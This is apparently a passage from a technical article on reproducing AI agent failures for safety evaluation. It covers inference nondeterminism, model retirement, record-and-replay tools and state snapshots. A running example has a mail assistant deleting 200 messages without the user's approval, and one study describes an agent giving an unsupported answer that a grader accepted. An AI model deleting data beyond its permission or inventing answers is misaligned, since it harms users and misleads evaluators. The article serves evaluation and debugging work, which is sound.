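|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Part of the problem is that in some of Gemma's layers, each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether it needs to enforce that window, which also affects how it divides up the sums. So one user's long request can change the arithmetic for every other request in the batch.

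These results are less serious than they look because the tests count a difference in the last bit of any logit as a mismatch, and most such differences would not change a token. LMSYS had compared the text of replies from Qwen3-8B and found that they were identical within each deterministic test. But an evaluator can't assume that a deterministic mode that works for one model will work for another.

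Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. Its determinism is also supported by proofs, most of them machine-checked, that assume the compiler and GPU behave as specified. On a simulated agent workload, it was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than SGLang's. It runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, so it cannot run many of the largest open-weight models. Splitting a model across several GPUs adds another source of variation, because the number of GPUs also affects the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) presents kernels that produce bit-identical results regardless of the number of GPUs.

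### Why long agent runs are more exposed

Agents create server conditions that the simplest determinism tests leave out. By step 62 the prompt is long, and the server is likely to process it in chunks. LMSYS explains how another user's prompt can affect where it is split. Suppose a server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together. It processes all of the first prompt and fills the remaining space with the first 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were shorter, the second would be split later. SGLang's deterministic mode allows splits only at fixed intervals.

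The difference between prefill and decode arises at every step. When the mail assistant writes its reply at step 20, the server computes it token by token. At step 21, that reply is part of the prompt. If the server still has the intermediate results in its cache, it reuses them. If it has deleted them to free memory, it processes the reply again as prompt text, handling many tokens at once and perhaps adding numbers in a different order. The agent's timing can affect which of these happens, since a slow tool call gives the server more time to clear the cache.

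A rerun makes this worse because the server computes the cache differently. In the original run, it probably built up the cache over 61 steps. An evaluator who restores step 62 from a log a week later sends the entire history as a new prompt, so the server has to process all 61 earlier replies in prefill. The logits may then differ, even on an idle server with the same hardware.

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM in its default mode on Llama3.1-8B. Its results matched in 177 of 296 batching comparisons, 53 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode, and 3 of 14 for cache reuse. Tests on short, isolated prompts therefore provide little evidence about agents. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, checked CORUN's determinism on 32 prompts per model, with at most eight output tokens each. They also argue mathematically that determinism holds for longer outputs, but that argument depends on every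 kernel behaving as they describe.

### What hosted services promise

Evaluators who run open-weight models can choose among these systems, but most of the strongest models are available only through their developers' services, where the developer controls the kernels, the batches and the cache.

The providers of those services never promised exact repeatability. In 2023 OpenAI added a seed setting and said its servers would make a "best effort" to return the same result. Each response included a fingerprint of the server configuration, which OpenAI expected to change a few times a year. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched. Anthropic likewise told programmers that a temperature of zero would not make results fully deterministic.

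By late 2026 even these partial controls were disappearing. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, accepts no custom temperature and does not return log-probabilities, so an evaluator can't tell whether a decision to delete was a near-tie. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra have to use OpenAI's newer Responses interface, because the older one doesn't support tool calls for that model. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer reported that the newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface released on October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, whatever the model. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead, which can change what the model tends to do but can't make a random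 draw repeatable.

The same model name can give different results on different dates. OpenAI regularly points "chat-latest" at a newer model, but behavior can also change under names that aren't meant to move. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. It kept both names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that works from screenshots could have failed on September 24 and passed two days later with no change in its harness, prompt or model name. If the log gives the date of each call, an evaluator can at least see that the result changed around the time of the fix.

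Newer Claude models also restrict how an old conversation can be sent back and by whom. These models return their reasoning in blocks, which the harness includes in later requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* explain that with Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, a request fails if the harness has edited an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, if any other account sends such a block, the service removes it and still processes the request. An outside team reproducing a published failure from its log would therefore get a normal-looking reply, but from a model that had not received its own earlier reasoning.

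### When the model is gone

A model call cannot be reproduced once the provider retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests made after the retirement return an error. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, two months after the announcement and 14 months after the date in the model's name. It is due to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. OpenAI will shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, six months after giving notice. Any versions that customers have fine-tuned from it will also stop working.

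Once a model is retired, evaluators can still study its logs and feed its recorded replies to the harness, but they can't get new replies from it. They therefore can't continue a run from a saved step, measure how often a failure happens, or test whether a fix would have helped that model. They also can't rerun tests to check published safety findings about it. For example, *AgentCanary* singled out Claude Opus 4.6 for checking its stored notes more carefully than most agents do, and Anthropic may retire that model as early as February 5, 2027. Repeating the test on a successor would not show whether the finding about Opus 4.6 was correct.

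Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are still studying. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. Evaluators can keep their own copy of an open-weight model's weights, along with the serving software and its settings, and run the model indefinitely. They may also need the original type of GPU to reproduce its outputs bit for bit.

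### One path, repeated

If an evaluator runs the mail assistant on a fully deterministic server with the seed, prompts and tool results all fixed, the deletion at step 62 will happen every time. That is ideal for finding out how the deletion got past the harness, but a hundred reruns would give 100 deletions whatever the underlying rate. The evaluator has to vary the seed to estimate that rate.

Repeating a run with the same noise also tests only one of the possible draws. Suppose adding one word to the mail assistant's instructions moves the probabilities of "retry", "ask" and "delete" from 52%, 29% and 19% to 60%, 32% and 8%. With the same noise as before, the totals become −0.70, −1.05 and −1.03, so the assistant now retries. But it would still choose "delete" in 8% of draws, so the new word doesn't prevent deletions. Comparing two prompts under the same noise reduces the variance of the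 comparison, which can be useful, but only over many draws.

A new timestamp or login token in a tool result can be enough to change a close decision, even when no person has changed the prompt. A deterministic server will reproduce the new path as reliably as the old one.

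## Recording a run and replaying it

An evaluator can repeat a finished run even if the model never gives the same reply twice, because the harness can read the model's saved replies from a file instead of requesting new ones from a server.

### How rr replays an ordinary program

Programmers debugged ordinary software by replaying recorded runs long before they built agents. The debugger rr, which began at Mozilla, saves only what comes into a program from outside, then executes the program's own instructions again. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that this works because processors are mostly deterministic.

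For rr, "outside" mainly means the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program makes requests to the kernel through *system calls*, for example to read a file or send data over a network, and rr records the results. On replay, rr runs the program up to the next system call, skips the call and puts the recorded result into the program's memory. So if a program deleted a file in the original run, replaying it with rr does not delete any files.

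When several threads run at once, the outcome can also depend on which of them reaches a piece of data first. To control this, rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them. It finds the same moment on replay by counting the conditional branches (if-then decisions) that the processor has completed. Recording four of the five test programs took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as running them normally. The fifth, a software build that started more than 2,000 processes and normally uses several cores, took almost eight times as long.

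O'Callahan and colleagues also found that a small replay error often has no visible effect until much later, so they filled rr with consistency checks to make it stop close to the cause. Replays of agent runs need the same checks, since a wrong tool result at step 20 may have no obvious effect until step 62.

The boundary can be set above the kernel. In *R2*, a 2008 recorder for Windows programs, Guo, Wang and colleagues let developers choose which functions to record. The chosen functions must completely separate the program from the outside world. Suppose the mail assistant's search and archive tools use the same mail client, and an evaluator records only the search tool. On replay, searches return last week's messages while the archive tool works on today's mailbox. R2 also requires every source of chance to be on the recorded side of the boundary and forbids the two sides from sharing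 unrecorded variables. A higher-level boundary can make recordings much smaller. When Guo and colleagues recorded calls to a database library instead of calls to Windows, the log shrank by up to 99%.

### Recording and replaying an agent

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adapts the debugger's approach to agents by treating the model call as the one input that nobody can make deterministic. SymTrace, the tool built for *Repair or Resample?*, shows how this works in detail. During the original run, it does the following at every model or tool call:

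1. It saves the request. For a model call this includes the messages, the settings and the list of tools, and for a tool call it is the tool's name and arguments.
2. It lets the real call go ahead and saves the result, together with its position in the run.
3. It passes the result to the harness, which continues as usual.

To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the harness from the same task, starting state and configuration. Then, at every call:

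1. It compares the new request and its position with the next saved record.
2. If they match, it returns the saved result without making the real call.
3. If they don't match, it stops and reports the first difference.
4. If the evaluator has chosen a step at which to go live, it makes real calls from that step on.

SymTrace stores all it needs for this in a *replay bundle*:

> S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

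T is the task, s₀ the starting state, c the configuration, and R the ordered list of requests and results. G is a graph of which events depended on which others, and O is the order in which the events happened. SymTrace saves O separately because, when agents work in parallel, the same dependencies can allow several orders.

The paper gives four conditions under which a replay is faithful:

- The task, the starting state, the code and the configuration stay the same.
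- Given the same state, input and results, the harness's own code always does the same thing.
- The recorder captures every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replayer checks the position and content of a request before it returns a saved result, and checks the rebuilt events against the originals.

None of these requires a deterministic model. The second and third are the hardest to verify, because process state such as AppWorld's list of cancelled login tokens can affect a run without appearing in any recorded request.

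### Deciding whether two requests match

The matching rule determines which errors a replay can catch. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running agents that finds a saved reply by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the request. A request's content alone does not always identify the right record. If the mail assistant lists its inbox before and after archiving some messages, the two requests are identical but the results differ, so the replayer must also use the order of the requests.

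Chronicle, a tool by two Microsoft engineers, matches calls to saved results by function name and count, so the third call to a function gets the third saved result for that function (Chawla and Koul, 2026). Replay stops if the harness calls a function more or fewer times than before, but not if only the order of calls to different functions changes. In the mail example, Chronicle would miss a harness that started deleting before it asked for approval, as long as it still made each call once. SymTrace would catch this because it checks both order and content.

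An exact comparison can also be too strict. OpenAI's service attaches a new random ID to each tool call, which would make every replay fail at the first tool call. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that replaces these IDs with standard ones before comparing requests. Evaluators have to choose such exceptions carefully, because a rule that ignored every login token would hide the difference Liu and Lu found in AppWorld.

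Tools also differ in what they do after a mismatch. ActiveGraph's permissive mode, the default when it loads a run, sends an unmatched request to the live model and carries on. Its strict mode runs the agent's code again, compares every event with the log and stops at the first difference. Nakajima notes that code reading the clock directly will pass in permissive mode and fail in strict mode. An evaluator who reports a successful replay should therefore name the mode, since a permissive replay may contain new model replies.

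*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that stops a replay at any divergence but, by default, lets the agent continue if the recorder itself fails. That default is sensible in ordinary use, because a bug in the recorder shouldn't interrupt a customer's work. But it can leave gaps in a recording that the evaluator may not notice until a replay stops.

### Where to intercept the calls

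The simplest place to record an agent is the network. agrepl, a command-line tool, puts a proxy between the agent and the internet and saves every web request and response. According to agrepl's repository, this needs no changes to the agent's code and works with any programming language. During replay, agrepl blocks all outgoing traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads. The median step took 98.3% less time, presumably mostly because replay doesn't wait for a model or an outside service.

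A network recorder also captures what the agent sent, which may differ from what a framework writes in its log. But it misses everything that happens inside the machine. In a conference talk, *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), Chawla and Koul object that local searches, in-process tools and memory never touch the network. The mail assistant's saved note, for example, is a file on disk. If someone edits it after the original run and the harness rereads it during replay, the harness will build a different prompt and the proxy will have no record of the cause.

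Chronicle records calls to functions that the developer marks with a one-line annotation. These can include a local search or a read from memory, so the developer can cover everything that a proxy would miss. But if the developer forgets to mark a function that depends on the clock or on an outside service, it runs live during replay, and Chronicle does not check it. Chronicle also records only a marked function's input and output. If the function changed a file during the original run, replay returns the same output but does not repeat the change.

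SymTrace records runs through hooks in the frameworks that developers use to build agents. A framework already routes model and tool calls through a few known places, so one adapter can record every agent built with it and identify which agent made each call. But each framework needs its own adapter, and the adapter can't capture anything the framework doesn't expose. For example, if a tool requests data from a second service, the record shows only the call to the tool.

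Blocking the network during replay, as agrepl does, would be a useful addition to the other two methods. If a developer forgot to mark a call to an outside service, the call would fail visibly instead of returning new data.

### Turning an incident into a test

"Replay" means different things in different tools, as the companion paper on *NovaFabric* (2026) points out. Some tools send the saved inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. Others return the saved answers, and only this kind of replay is deterministic.

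A full replay, in which every model reply and tool result comes from the recording, tests whether the harness still parses the replies, builds the same prompts and sends the same requests to its tools. It can't show what the model would do next time, because it never calls the model. Docker suggests running 100 versions of an agent's configuration against one recording to save money. Such a test might reveal that a version crashes, but the replies all come from the original configuration, so it can't show whether new instructions would improve the model's behavior. Docker advises making a new recording when the instructions change significantly.

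Chronicle offers a compromise called *cut-point replay*, in which the evaluator chooses some calls to run live and takes the rest from the recording. Suppose the mail assistant's developer adds a check to the delete tool that blocks any deletion the user hasn't approved. The test replays the run up to step 62 and serves the recorded model reply, which contains the request to delete 200 messages. The delete tool then runs live, with the new check, on the same request that caused the damage. The test passes if the tool blocks the deletion, and it will fail if someone later removes the check. The tool must work on a copy of the mailbox, since a faulty check would otherwise let it delete real mail.

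If the block succeeds, the recorded reply for step 63 no longer fits, because the model wrote it after a deletion. The evaluator can end the test there or call the live model, whose reply will again vary from run to run.

Cut-point replay suits this fix because the check runs after the model's reply. If the developer instead changes the harness to reload the user's rule after compaction, the prompts from step 41 onwards will differ. The recorded replies will no longer match those prompts, so only new model calls can show whether the model would follow the restored rule.

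Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents. In one, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. In others, the agent sends money in the wrong currency, emails too many people or deletes a production file. Each incident has a faulty tool, a version with a guard, and a version with a harmless change to that guard. In all six cases, the faulty tool failed the cut-point tests and the other two versions passed. They also tried full stubbing, which returns the recorded result for every call, including calls to the tool. All three versions failed these tests because the recorded result was always the unsafe one.

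They then used *mutation testing*, which makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests detect them. They generated 192 altered guards, for example by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point tests detected 51. Full stubbing detected none, because a test that never runs the tool can't detect a change in it.

None of the 141 changes that went unnoticed allowed the recorded unsafe action. In 110, the change made no difference to how the guard handled the recorded request, so no test built from these recordings could have caught it. The other 31 altered details that the test ignored on purpose, such as a status label, and still blocked the action. But as the 110 show, one incident tests only one input. A guard that blocks deletions of more than 100 messages would pass the mail assistant's test and still allow the agent to delete 90.

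This is evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it works on long runs of real agents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and tests together. Each agent has only three steps, and a fixed program stands in for the model. Chronicle can't record parallel tool calls. It also can't yet re-raise recorded errors during replay, so it could not reproduce the mail server timeout at step 61 that led to the deletion if that timeout reached the harness as an error.

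The tests are fast enough to run after every code change. Recording adds about 23 microseconds per call, and all six cut-point tests together take 3.6 milliseconds. A test that makes a live call to a real model would take much longer and cost money.

### Replaying up to the failure

*Repair or Resample?* used real model calls to measure how often a failure returns when the steps before it are fixed. The researchers ran 200 web tasks once in each of three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), using deepseek-v4-flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three people independently marked the earliest event in each failed run at which an agent could have corrected the error, and a fourth made the final decision.

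The researchers then made three plain reruns and three replays of each failure. In the replays, SymTrace served recorded results up to the marked event and ran everything from there live, with the prompt unchanged. A language-model judge decided whether each new run had failed in the same way.

| | Same failure in a single run | Same failure in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 67.97% | 41.42% |
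| Replay, then live | 80.78% | 52.43% |

If every failure had the same 80.78% chance of recurring on each replay, about 52.7% would recur three times in a row, which is very close to the observed figure. The same calculation for plain reruns gives 31%, well below the observed 41%, so failures probably differ considerably in how likely they are to recur on a plain rerun.

Errors in the replayed events don't explain why replay falls short of 100%, since all 6,159 of them matched the originals. One reason is that most replays fixed very little of the run. In 71% of cases, SymTrace replayed only two or three events before going live. The advantage over plain reruns, in percentage points, was larger when it replayed more:

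| Events replayed | Advantage in a single run | Advantage in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 9.80 | 6.82 |
| 4 to 8 | 17.76 | 18.69 |
| 9 or more | 25.69 | 27.08 |

This is encouraging for long runs, but late failures may differ from early ones in other ways, and even nine events is far fewer than the mail assistant's 61 steps.

The live part of the run also varied. In one case, three replays had identical histories, but the model then gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia's service had answered the original request but rejected the replayed agent for sending too many requests. The researchers also checked 72 of the judge's decisions and found five clear errors. In all five, the judge had missed a failure that recurred, so the true reproduction rates may be slightly higher.

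The 80.78% therefore mostly measures how repeatable these failures are once their history is fixed, not how accurate the replay is.

Another problem is that replay doesn't repeat the agent's changes to the outside world. If the mail assistant created a folder at step 30, replay returns the recorded success message but creates no folder. When the run goes live at step 62, the agent may try to use a folder that isn't there. The evaluator has to restore the mailbox separately or repeat the earlier changes on a copy. Of the 200 tasks in the study, 70 involved changing data, and the researchers kept every failure in the analysis whether or not the live part depended on earlier changes. Some of the variation may come from changes that were missing when the run went live.

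### Repairs that succeed by luck

A developer who changes a prompt, reruns a failed task and sees it succeed may have fixed the problem or may have got a better reply by chance. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility*, the documentation of a system that saves the result of each step in a workflow, recommends restarting from the step that failed, correcting the prompt and watching the step complete. Restarting there removes variation from the earlier steps, but the new reply still varies by chance. If the mail assistant behaved like the agent in the compaction experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a fix that did nothing would appear to work in about 63% of reruns that lost the user's rule.

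*Repair or Resample?* measured how often reruns change the result. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A single success on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can do it reliably.

The researchers tried three ways of repeating the whole task for the 536 failures, with up to three attempts each. Plain reruns succeeded on 6.90%. Showing the agent its old answer and asking it to reflect succeeded on 4.29%, and adding general criticism of the answer succeeded on 3.73%. The differences from plain reruns were not statistically significant.

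Even some of the successes were not real repairs. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved did not contain the data. With reflection or criticism, the agent said it couldn't determine the answer. In a plain rerun, it answered 30%, based on general historical patterns, and the grader marked this correct. A safety evaluator who counted that run as repaired would reward the agent for an unsupported claim.

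The researchers also tested a targeted repair. A set of rules and a language-model judge looked for symptoms such as a repeated action or an ignored error. When they found one, SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that event, told the agent what was wrong and let it continue. This fixed 20.15% of failures in one attempt. Intervening at a random event with a general request to recheck the work fixed 3.73%, and intervening at the last event fixed 1.31%, so another chance to answer can't explain most of the improvement.

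The cause is less clear because the targeted repair differed from the random one in both its place and its advice, and the study did not test these separately. Giving the general advice at the suspicious event would have helped to distinguish their effects. The grader checked only the final result, so the Chicago problem could affect targeted repairs too.

The comparison with whole reruns is harder to trust. For CrewAI, plain reruns left 177 failures unrepaired after three attempts each, or 531 attempts, yet the paper reports only 254 API calls for them. Either the count omits many calls, or many attempts ended before making one, in which case the reruns had less chance to repair failures than the three-attempt limit suggests. The results also come from one model, and most failures remained unrepaired under every method.

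### Secrets and personal data in recordings

A useful recording of the mail assistant would contain the user's mail, and it might also contain passwords, login tokens and the developer's private instructions. Developers often want to store such recordings with their code or send them to colleagues. agrepl's *Why Local-First?* recommends keeping recordings on the developer's machine, although the tool also has a command for sharing a run with a team.

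Chronicle removes secrets before it saves a record. Docker's recorder removes the request headers that carry API keys, and Docker describes the resulting files as safe to store with code. But the recorder still saves the body of each request, which would contain the agent's prompt and the user's mail.

Removing data can also interfere with replay. If the recorder replaces a login token with a placeholder, it has to make the same replacement in new requests before comparing them with the recorded ones, or they won't match. The harness may depend on the removed information. For instance, if it treats messages from the user's own company differently, a placeholder that hides the sender's domain can make the replay diverge from the recording. Replacing only the part of the address before the domain would avoid this.

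## Checking that a restored state matches the original

Replaying a log can return the mail assistant's harness to step 62, but it doesn't restore the mailbox. To continue from there with live tools, an evaluator also has to restore the agent's files, notes and running programs, then check whether they match the original.

### Two ways back to a step

The evaluator can start from a copy of the original mailbox and carry out the recorded actions again. The model's replies still come from the log, but the tools actually run, so the folder that the assistant created at step 30 exists again by step 62. This requires only a log and a copy of the starting state. However, anything the tools take in from outside can change, such as the time, a login token or a random server error. Re-executing the actions also repeats their outside effects, so if the assistant sent a message at step 35, the tools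 send a second one.

Alternatively, the evaluator can load a snapshot that the harness saved at step 62. This avoids rerunning the first 61 steps. But a snapshot contains only what its designer chose to save. A copy of the mailbox and the memory folder, for example, leaves out all process state.

The parts of a snapshot also have to come from the same moment. If the files came from step 61 and the processes from step 62, a restored program might look for a message that isn't there yet. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that recovers agents from crashes during training, compares the usual ways of saving state. A log preserves the agent's history but no files. The version-control program Git preserves only some of the files, and a copy of the whole file system leaves out running programs. A process checkpoint saves running programs but not the files they use.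 Belayer therefore saves history, files and processes together, after one action has finished and before the next begins.

Restoring a run by snapshot or by re-execution can fail without an error message, so the evaluator has to compare the restored state with the original. The training system in *Occamy-1.0* (2026) can use either method, and it sets aside any run whose state has drifted so that the drift doesn't count as a failure of the model.

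### Re-executing 71 failed runs

Liu and Lu re-executed all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each attempt started in a fresh copy of AppWorld with no network access.

Liu and Lu tried to reproduce each run using the settings declared in the archive, including the random seed. They also tried using the same settings but resetting the random-number generator to that seed before every interaction. They made two attempts per run with each method, 284 in total, and counted a run as reproduced by a method only if both attempts with that method matched the original.

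| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest comparison, 26 more runs matched with the resets than under the declared settings. AppWorld gives each login token a random expiry time, so a run that logs in repeatedly depends heavily on the state of the random number generator. All 41 runs with at most one login matched either way. Of the 30 runs with more logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 matched with the resets.

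The problem was worst in long runs. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions, the declared settings reproduced four and the resets reproduced 21. Long runs also tended to use more apps and log in more often, so length itself may not have been the cause.

Without the text requirement, the gap shrank from 26 runs to the four in which the phone app's data differed. Liu and Lu sorted the rows and compared them, which confirmed that the difference wasn't just in the order of the logged changes. The resets made all four runs match the archive.

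The run missing from the bottom two rows completed at most 91 of its 99 interactions, even with ten minutes per attempt. Liu and Lu list its final state as unknown because an unfinished attempt is not evidence of a mismatch.

Liu and Lu also found that the timing of the comparison matters. After AppWorld's grader has run, the function that exports the database can read from a different copy. Comparing states at that point would have reduced the strict matches from 42 to 35 under the declared settings and from 68 to 58 with the resets. Exporting from the original copy corrected all ten affected runs with resets. Evaluators can avoid the problem by saving the final state before grading.

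### A run that passed every check

Only one run with repeated logins matched under the declared settings. It had 20 logins, and its first token survived a logout in one rerun but not in the other. It matched because its code printed only the first token, so the text comparison did not cover the other 19.

The treatments produced different tokens because AppWorld builds each token partly from its expiry time. AppWorld's clock does not advance during a run, so resetting the generator before each login gives every login the same expiry time and token.

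After logging out, Liu and Lu's test program also tried to create a playlist with the first token. This worked only in the rerun with 20 different tokens. To confirm the cause, they made the program log out with the first token in both reruns, and AppWorld rejected its later requests both times. When they made it log out with a different token, AppWorld accepted the later requests in both reruns, although only one of the two planned pairs of attempts finished.

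The original run's logs contain only one token. The rerun under the declared settings had therefore differed from the original in a way that changed what the agent could do next, yet it had passed every check.

In a second test on the same two reruns, Liu and Lu sent an identical request for a password-reset code in each. The replies were identical, but AppWorld stored different codes. When they set both random-number generators to the same position, the stored data matched. Either code might be valid, but the difference would matter if a later recorded action entered the original code.

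Liu and Lu picked this run because it was informative, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur. In their small check on another benchmark, BFCL, 12 runs matched on everything they compared. To show what a check can miss, they also made two copies of a BFCL file system, one of which had lost track of the folder the agent was working in. Both copies passed the comparison, but the next command created a file in the right folder in one and in the top-level folder in the other.

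### Snapshots that agree with one another

A common way to test a snapshot is to restore it several times and compare the copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that the copies can all match each other and still be wrong.

The experiment used 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks, with two rates of random tool failure. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference between two continuations had to come from the environment. Each state was restored five times, and the copies were identical byte for byte. The continuations were then compared with one another and with the original, uninterrupted run.

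| States that differed, out of 24 | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy, compared with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by re-executing the actions, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the random stream's position, compared with the live run | 0 | 0 |

The snapshot did not include the position in the random-number stream that decided which tool calls failed. If the live run has used 60 numbers when it reaches step 61, its next tool call depends on the 61st, but every copy restored with the same seed starts again from the first. The copies therefore get the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that two unrelated streams would have produced differences in about 45% and 84% of states at the two failure rates.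 The restored copies differed from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, so using the same seed barely helped.

The seed did hide the fault, though. In an earlier experiment without a seed, the five copies disagreed in 17 of 24 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher one, which would have alerted anyone who compared them. With a seed, only a comparison with a separate run could reveal the fault, either the live run or one rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions. Re-execution was reliable here because the researchers knew how the original run had been seeded. In AppWorld, Liu and Lu had to work from declared settings that left out an important detail.

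The problem did not show in the final grade because the script retried a failed call until it succeeded, so extra failures made the run longer without changing the result. An agent might respond differently. The mail assistant deleted 200 messages after a single timeout, and a restored run without that timeout might have archived them as planned. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change a model's behavior.

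The byte comparison detected all 45 small changes that the researchers made on purpose, but it could not have caught the omission because it only checks what is in the snapshot. Another failure occurred when they restored AppWorld from copied database files. AppWorld kept using the databases already in memory instead of the restored files, and it reported no error. The researchers noticed only because they had compared the restored data with the saved data.

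Saving the stream's position fixed this environment for this script, but a different sequence of actions could still depend on other hidden state. None of the 24 states checked had a mismatch. Even if they had been a random sample, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14%, and they weren't chosen randomly.

### What checkpoint systems save

Many agent tools can now rewind, but they restore very different amounts of state. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that tracks changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but not those made with shell commands, so rewinding won't bring back a file that the agent deleted from the command line. Google's agent toolkit restores one session's state but not state that belongs to the user or the whole app. If the mail assistant kept its notes at the user level, a run restored to step 40 could read a note that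 the assistant wrote at step 55.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's history and working folder. It saves the folder's contents in a separate Git repository at every model or tool call. To go back, it reads the earlier history from the log and restores the matching files without rerunning the old actions. It does not restore running programs or anything outside the folder. Inside the folder, it leaves files that hold secrets unchanged, deletes caches, and doesn't recreate empty directories.

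An experiment with AgentRewind suggests that rewinding an agent's history without its files can be worse than not rewinding at all. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rewinding and 87.8% with the full system. When the system rewound the history but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, presumably because the agent was acting on a history that no longer described its files.

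DeltaBox restores running programs as well. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, start from the observation that very little changes between two steps of a coding agent, so a snapshot can save just the changes. It works as follows:

1. The system waits until the agent has finished an action.
2. It makes the current layer of file changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top for new changes.
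3. It creates a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the running one until either changes something.
4. To restore the state, it switches back to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds, and the system does it while the agent waits for the model to avoid adding delay. Restoring a state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two systems that restore a whole virtual machine took about 425 and 644 milliseconds in the same tests. Copying the files back and re-executing the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, about half of it for the actions. The tests used search runs at most 15 levels deep, so re-execution would probably take longer for the mail assistant's 61 steps.

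If the tools run inside the saved process, a DeltaBox snapshot should include the position of their random-number stream, because that position is held in memory. But the only files it saves are those in the task's own folder. If the agent's memory folder is elsewhere on the disk, notes written after the snapshot would still be there after a restore. Restoring also doesn't reset the operating system's kernel or network connections.

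*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also undo an agent's changes to a remote database. Planarian pauses the local programs, saves their memory and files, and records how many remote requests the agent has made so far. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the old values. It also records which rows the agent adds. To return to a saved state, it undoes the requests made since then in reverse order, then restores the local files and programs. It refuses any request that it wouldn't be able to undo.

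In replays of recorded runs, Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the running time, mostly because it too can save states while the agent waits for the model. The prototype can undo changes only in SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Even then, undoing a change may not restore the database exactly. Databases often number new rows with a counter that doesn't go back when a row is deleted, so the next row could get a different number from the one in the original run.

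AgentRewind and Planarian were built to help agents recover from mistakes, so after a rewind they give the model a different prompt from the one it had in the original run. AgentRewind adds a note about the failed attempt to the agent's history. Planarian keeps the failed attempt in the history and adds a description of the restored state. This extra information can have a large effect. Without the notes, AgentRewind's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%. An evaluator who wants to reproduce the original step 62 has to remove the extra information.

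### Effects that can't be rolled back

Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email. The recipient may have read it, and a follow-up asking them to ignore it would be a new event. Similarly, a refund returns the money but leaves two transactions on the account. Dong and colleagues note that reversing a change on a remote service requires support from that service, or a system that holds the action back until it is safe to release.

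The simplest solution is to give the agent a simulated mail server or bank and include it in the snapshot. If the service has to be real, then before restoring the agent, the evaluator should block actions that can't be undone, because the restored agent may repeat them.

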